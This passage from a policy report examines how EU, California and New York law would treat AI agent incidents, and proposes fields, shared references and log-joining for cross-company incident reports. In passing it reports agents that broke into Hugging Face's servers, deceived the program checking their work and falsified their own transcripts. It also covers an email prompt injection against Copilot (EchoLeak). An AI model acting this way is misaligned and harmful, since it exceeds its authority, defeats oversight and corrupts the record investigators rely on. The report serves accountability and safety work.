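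However, a complaint has to allege that someone broke the Act. An outsider such as Michael Eisen, who watched two bots drive up the price of a textbook, can see that something odd is happening but has no reason to think anyone has broken a law on AI. Complaints are therefore a poor substitute for the confidential reporting channel that Fernández Ashman and colleagues want.

Better guidance would still not make their two best-known examples reportable, because neither petrol pricing nor share trading is on the high-risk list. The EU would have to change the list.

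### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

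This duty suits AI agents better than Article 73 does, since it doesn't depend on whether the agent works in a high-risk area. Its weakness is the trigger. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, as the draft guidance acknowledges, so for models companies have to rely on Commission guidelines and a voluntary Code of Practice. The code sets these deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
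- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the attack was reportable.

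The attack was probably reportable, although the Act mostly regulates models that a company has placed on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. The rest ran on a model that OpenAI was already selling, and the agents had broken into another company's servers, which is close to what the code means by a serious cybersecurity breach. That conclusion might have been different if every agent had used the unreleased model.

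When the duty began is also debatable. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had Hugging Face's credentials, so a five-day limit would have ended on 25 July. But on 27 June OpenAI's staff had seen agents using an earlier message board, and under a rule that counts from when a company becomes "aware", a regulator could ask what they should have understood then. Hugging Face knew about the break-in first, but Article 55 puts the duty on the model's provider, and Hugging Face didn't know whose model it was.

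A European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In September 2026, OpenAI also confirmed an incident involving a German wiki and promised to publish a disclosure framework within weeks. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU code has no deadline for that kind of event.

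By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked, among other things, how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The Commission would not have had to ask for the number of incidents if it had a reliable reporting system.

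GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Even a prompt report would therefore contain mainly what the provider chose to look for. Outsiders could read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them to.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

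- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

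California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of several things listed in the law, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control. The complaint about single occurrences therefore applies more to California's law than to the EU's.

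SB 53 covers incidents involving "one or more" of a developer's models, so an attack by hundreds of copies of the same model can qualify. But each developer reports only on its own models, and a business that only operates an agent has no duty to report. If two businesses' agents harmed each other, the developers would have to learn of it from their customers or through their own monitoring.

California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Nobody has reported an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three categories. The attack comes closer to the fourth, because OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the program they thought was checking their work, and some falsified parts of their own transcripts. Their test measured hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. The officials'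 view therefore depends largely on whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer judges first.

The public will learn little from these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, but an agent-to-agent incident would be hard to recognise in it. Unlike the EU's draft guidance, the law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

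New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The main difference is its shorter deadline, which will give developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Reporting sooner could save logs that would be gone after 15 days. But the deadline helps only if an event is reportable, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face may fall below New York's threshold too.

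The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers in general to report incidents. Bills to regulate frontier AI are pending in Congress, and any that do not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Four cases under the present laws

The table shows who would have to report each case under these AI laws if it happened again in December 2026 and affected people in the EU, California and New York.

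| Case | Who would have to report it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher margins at petrol stations | Nobody | Petrol pricing isn't a high-risk use under Article 73, and the software isn't a frontier model |
| A Flash Crash among trading algorithms | Nobody | Share trading isn't a high-risk use, and the algorithms aren't frontier models |
| A lopsided bargain between two agents | Nobody | Ordinary buying and selling isn't a high-risk use, and the loss is too small for Article 55 or SB 53 |
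| The attack on Hugging Face | Probably OpenAI, to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c) | California officials considered it below SB 53's threshold, and the RAISE Act isn't in force yet |

Adding petrol pricing or commercial negotiation to the high-risk list would probably not be enough. The draft guidance treats damage to property as serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. A driver who pays €2 too much for a tank of petrol can still use the petrol. The OECD's definition treats financial loss as harm to property, but the draft is mostly about damaged objects, so it is a poor fit for agents that trade and bargain.

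The answer for the Flash Crash could change if the traders were AI agents running on one of the largest general-purpose models. Article 55 might then apply, if investors' losses counted as serious harm to property. In California, large losses would not be enough without one of the listed kinds of conduct, such as an agent evading control. US regulators would at least have the share orders in the Consolidated Audit Trail, because firms must report them whether or not anything goes wrong.

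Other laws put the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an incident. The EU's NIS2 directive requires essential and important organisations, such as electricity suppliers, to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Financial firms have a similar duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and data-protection law covers breaches of personal data. The affected organisation can report under these laws without knowing whose agent was responsible.

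These laws can also keep incidents out of the AI records. If a provider of a system in one of the listed high-risk areas already has an equivalent reporting duty, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights laws. If two agents managing an electricity grid caused a six-hour blackout by responding to each other's adjustments, the supplier would report it under NIS2, and a researcher searching the Article 73 reports would probably not find it.

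Article 73 might not cover the blackout even without this exception, because it covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. The draft guidance's examples include destroyed equipment that takes years to replace and financial records that nobody can restore. A six-hour blackout doesn't meet that standard, and neither do prices that recover in twenty minutes.

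## What an agent-to-agent incident report should contain

A company can meet a legal duty to report an incident without explaining what caused it. Most proposals for better reports start with the case of one agent at one company. The evidence they ask for is useful, but when two companies' agents cause harm together, someone also has to match one company's records to the other's.

### Evidence about one agent

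Ezell and colleagues ask what evidence would confirm or rule out each possible cause of an incident. Some causes lie in how developers built the agent, such as its training or standing instructions. Others lie in the situation, such as a malicious web page or a tool that stops working. The rest are errors in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. An investigator needs three kinds of record to tell these causes apart.

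| Record | What it can reveal | What goes in the report | What the company keeps for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent read, how it reasoned and what it did | A redacted version | Complete inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Whether a design choice or a recent update contributed | The exact version and settings | Training details, a history of changes, and a way to rerun the same version |
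| Tool information | Whether a tool failed or gave the agent too much access | Each tool's name, version and functions | The agent's requests, the tool's responses and errors, and its state before and after |

The agent's written reasoning can help identify all three kinds of cause. Public accounts of EchoLeak, for example, don't explain why Microsoft 365 Copilot followed the instructions in the crafted email. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised the text as malicious and followed it anyway. These faults probably need different repairs, and the written reasoning might show which one occurred.

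Text transcripts take up little storage. If a company's agents make a million deals a year and each transcript is 200,000 tokens long, at about four characters a token, the total is 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Screenshots from agents that use a web browser would take up far more space. For text, protecting and reading the data is a bigger burden than storing it. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face needed AI agents to search about 1,300 transcripts.

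Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some customers agreements to store no data by default. An operator with such an agreement would have to keep its own logs, or investigators might have no record of an incident.

### Delegation, memory and messages

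In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to list 17 kinds of information that a report should cover. They focus on security incidents, in which someone attacks an agent, but they think the same description of an agent could also be used for accidents.

Several fields in the report would compare what the design allowed with what happened. They would record the agent's intended and actual autonomy, the tools it could use and those it used, and the agents that were supposed to take part and those that did. For example, a company might believe that a person approves every large purchase, while the report shows that the agent completed one alone.

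The delegation field traces a task back to the person or agent that started it, through everyone who passed it on. This helps investigators tell whether a bad instruction was there from the start, or whether an agent garbled it or an attacker inserted it along the way. The report should also give the identity the agent used for each action. An agent may use a user's permissions or its own account, and investigators need to know which to tell whether it exceeded its authority.

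The proposal asks for all the data the agent read from memory and every change it wrote there. Ezell and colleagues' framework has no separate field for this. These records matter because a false note can cause harm long after an agent saves it. In the AI Village, for example, four agents took an empty file as proof that a contact list existed. If the agent can edit its own memory, the report needs a full copy of that memory, since the version that misled the agent may no longer exist.

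The interaction fields cover every message between the agents, the protocols they used to communicate, and the trust boundaries, meaning whose instructions each agent was supposed to accept. They would show, for instance, whether an agent had treated a stranger's message as an order from its operator.

Pustozerova and colleagues leave some practical questions open, including which fields should be compulsory and how much of the activity before and after an incident a company should log. Their list also works best when one company runs all the agents. When another company's agent is involved, the reporting company can't fill in the fields on that agent's memory, reasoning and instructions, and it can trace the delegation chain only within its own systems.

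### An order placed six times

In an invented case, a hotel's buying agent orders 400 towels at $6 each from a supplier's selling agent. If the buying agent receives no confirmation within 60 seconds, it resends the order under a new message number. It accepts only a confirmation that contains the latest number, and it gives up after six attempts.

The selling agent treats each new message number as a new order. It normally replies within a few seconds, but today a slow stock check means each reply takes 90 seconds. By the time a confirmation arrives, the buying agent has already moved on to the next number, so it ignores the reply. The supplier ends up with confirmed orders for 2,400 towels, worth $14,400, although the hotel wanted only $2,400 worth.

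The hotel's report would describe an unresponsive supplier. The hotel's agent tried six times, received no valid confirmation and bought towels elsewhere. Days later, the supplier tried to deliver goods that the hotel believed it had never bought.

A report by the supplier would describe a hotel that refused deliveries after its authorised buyer had placed six correctly written orders and the selling agent had confirmed them all. Nothing in the supplier's log looks like an AI failure, so the supplier may treat the matter as an unpaid bill and never file an incident report.

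With the middle repeats left out, the joined record looks like this:

| Time | Event | Hotel's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Buying agent sends message 1 | Order sent | New order |
| 10:01:00 | Buying agent sends message 2 | No reply, trying again | New order |
| 10:01:30 | Selling agent confirms message 1 | Old number, ignored | Order confirmed |
| 10:02:00 | Buying agent sends message 3 | No reply, trying again | New order |
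| 10:02:30 | Selling agent confirms message 2 | Old number, ignored | Order confirmed |
| 10:06:00 | Buying agent gives up | Supplier unavailable | No entry |
| 10:06:30 | Selling agent confirms message 6 | Request closed, ignored | Order confirmed |

Each confirmation arrived 30 seconds after the buying agent had stopped waiting for it. There would have been only one order if the supplier had replied within a minute, and two if the buying agent had accepted late confirmations. The harm depended on both companies' rules, and either company could prevent a repeat by changing its own.

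The memory field might also show that the buying agent recorded the supplier as unresponsive. The hotel's other agents may then avoid that supplier, even though it answered every message.

Some disputes between agents can be explained from one side's log. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent that negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, the buyer lowers the agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's own records would be enough to explain this, because the seller's agent did nothing unusual.

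### Joining the two logs

Reid and colleagues list several measures that would make records from different organisations easier to combine. They present these measures as options and make no policy recommendations. The Australian government, which paid for the study, has not committed to any of them.

#### Identifiers

Each running agent needs its own identifier, linked to an operator that the other side can verify. Six identical orders might be genuine if the hotel had six agents buying for six branches, so the supplier has to know that they all came from one agent. Reid and colleagues warn that companies lose this information when several agents share an account, or when one agent serves several people and nobody records whom each task was for.

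Companies already have technology for linking agents to their owners internally. Identifying a stranger's agent is much harder because no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free certificates. Cancelling a credential is also difficult because the issuer may be unable to reach everyone who might rely on it.

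Identifiers would help most with accidents between honest companies, because an attacker can leave them out or register many identities and pose as many different parties.

#### A shared reference

Both companies also need to record the same reference for the whole purchase beside every related entry. The buying agent used a new message number for each attempt, so message numbers can't connect the six orders. A shared reference would connect them, and the selling agent could also have used it to recognise the repeats. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such reference and connected their investigations only by luck.

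#### Clocks

Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems in reporting. In the towel case, a small clock error could shift the blame. If the supplier's clock were 40 seconds slow, its log would time the first confirmation at 10:00:50, and the hotel's agent would seem to have ignored a reply that arrived within the minute.

Investigators could detect this error if both logs recorded when messages arrived as well as when they left. The supplier's log would show the first order arriving about 40 seconds before the hotel sent it, which is impossible. Share trading needs clocks that agree to within milliseconds, but within one second would probably be enough for an ordinary purchase.

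#### Records that neither side can quietly change

In a dispute over $14,400, each company has a reason to edit its log in its own favor. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log that would reveal any later change, with each company digitally signing its own entries. A signature shows who vouched for an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true.

The agent shouldn't be able to write to this log. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter records to hide what it did, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their own transcripts.

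#### Retention

A record joined from two logs can go back only as far as the shorter one. Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though the Digital Omnibus has postponed that rule. The Act doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool requests, changes to memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues add that six months may be too short if an attacker plants false information gradually.

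For purchases, a sensible minimum would be to keep records for as long as either company can dispute the bill. When one company reports an incident, the other should also have to stop deleting related records, since a hotel that orders towels, for example, may not know that anything is wrong until they arrive.

### Who may see both sides

Even if the two logs have matching references and clocks, someone must have the right to read both. US share trading has the Consolidated Audit Trail, which regulators can search. A private marketplace could require similar access in its contracts. Reid and colleagues suggest that such marketplaces also require members to share incident reports with each other. On the open internet, there may be no contract between the two operators and no organisation with authority over both.

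The companies' strongest objection is that transcripts contain secrets. The hotel's transcript may include details about guests and the most it would pay for towels, a figure the supplier would like to know. But an investigator could explain the six orders without seeing either, using only the messages, their times and the two rules about waiting and numbering.

Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses, and suggest different levels of detail for public reports, technical reconstruction and court cases. For two businesses, the division might look like this:

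| Information | Other company | Independent investigator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, shared reference and times | Yes | Yes | No |
| Messages between the agents | Yes, it already has them | Yes | A summary |
| Software versions and recent changes | Where relevant | Yes | A general description |
| Reasoning, memory, instructions and spending limits | No | Only what the case requires | No |
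| Type of failure, size of loss and repair | Yes | Yes | Yes, without names |

Sharing reports among competitors is riskier than sharing them between a buyer and a seller. If rival suppliers exchanged transcripts, they could learn each other's prices and discounts. Competitors' confidential data was central to the case against RealPage. An independent body could collect the reports, remove the commercial details and tell all suppliers only about the fault.

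Published statistics can leak secrets too. If a summary shows five incidents in a narrow category and one company filed four of them, that company learns that someone else had the fifth. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a company could even file false reports to make this easier. They recommend broad categories and no free text, so that no single report stands out.

That would protect companies but make reports much less useful. "Duplicate order" could describe a software bug, a fraud or the hotel's mismatched waiting times, and each needs a different fix. It would be better to keep a written account for investigators and publish an edited version when it can safely include enough detail.

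A detailed report may also help attackers. At Cline, the intruder seems to have copied text from a researcher's publicly visible tests. A reporting body could warn affected operators first, publish after they fix the flaw, and leave out the exact wording of an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a less obvious danger, that someone could attack a company to force it to file a report that exposes confidential information. This is another reason to limit what the public sees, but not what the company logs.

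### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

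The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists its four principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and an independent organisation runs the system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds the system but does not run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to trust a body that could also punish them.

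Pilots have a good reason to report their own mistakes. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot can avoid an FAA fine or licence suspension for a violation by reporting it to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been unintentional and must not involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may call the person who sent it. NASA then removes identifying details and destroys the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a confusing marking near a runway.

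A similar scheme could help people learn from the towel case even if a warehouse clerk had noticed the six orders and cancelled five. Nobody would have lost money, so neither company would have much reason to go to court or tell the press. But other hotels and suppliers may use the same software with the same waiting times, just as other airlines flew the same approach to Dulles.

NASA already combines several reports of one event into a single record, and reports from two operators would need to be combined in the same way. But a scheme for agents would have to join the operators' logs before destroying the originals, because they couldn't be matched afterwards. It would also need its own incentive for operators to report. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but a regulator's promise wouldn't protect the hotel from a claim by its supplier. Protecting the hotel would require a contract between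 the two companies, or a law that kept near-miss reports out of such disputes.

Voluntary reporting can exist alongside a legal duty to report. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, which has both compulsory and voluntary schemes that protect people who report honest mistakes.

The number of reports alone need not make a wide duty to report near misses unworkable, though some companies may fear too many trivial filings. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. Its analysts give every report a broad category and choose only some for full analysis. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports.

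Agents could overwhelm a reporting system more easily than pilots, though, because software can file reports automatically. If the hotel's fault affected a thousand purchases, a thousand separate filings would make other reports hard to find. One report with a count of the affected purchases would be more useful, and the operator could add to it as more cases appeared. Companies could keep isolated, harmless errors in their own logs and report them only when they recurred or came close to causing a serious loss.

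### Why reports need an exposure count

The number of reports NASA receives can't show how dangerous flying is. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA does not check the accounts, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The FAA advises that the data are good for identifying hazards but generally should not be used to determine trends. Kumar and colleagues cite the scheme as a precedent for treating their registry of agent incidents with the same caution.

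The scheme's history shows that the number of reports is a poor measure of risk. NASA received 39 per cent fewer reports in 2020 (65,656) than in 2019 (107,879), but the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020, so the fall is weak evidence about the risk of a single flight. Reports also rose 22-fold, from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, and the danger of flying certainly did not rise by that much.

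An exposure count would help here, as it did with chatbot conversations about self-harm. If two marketplaces each report 12 repeated orders in a year, but agents placed 60,000 orders on one and 6 million on the other, the reported rates are one in 5,000 and one in 500,000.

Operators could supply these totals by reporting how many deals their agents completed with other companies' agents each month. The shared reference would prevent double counting when the buyer and the seller both report a deal. Companies may consider their sales volumes confidential, but an independent body could publish only the total for the whole market.

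Unreported failures would still distort the comparison. If one marketplace encourages reporting more than the other, it will look more dangerous even if it isn't.

A marketplace could measure some failures without relying on reports. It could get a fairly reliable rate of repeated orders by counting the purchases in its joined logs whose shared reference appears on more than one confirmed order, then dividing by the total number of purchases. This wouldn't work for bad bargains, which look like ordinary sales.
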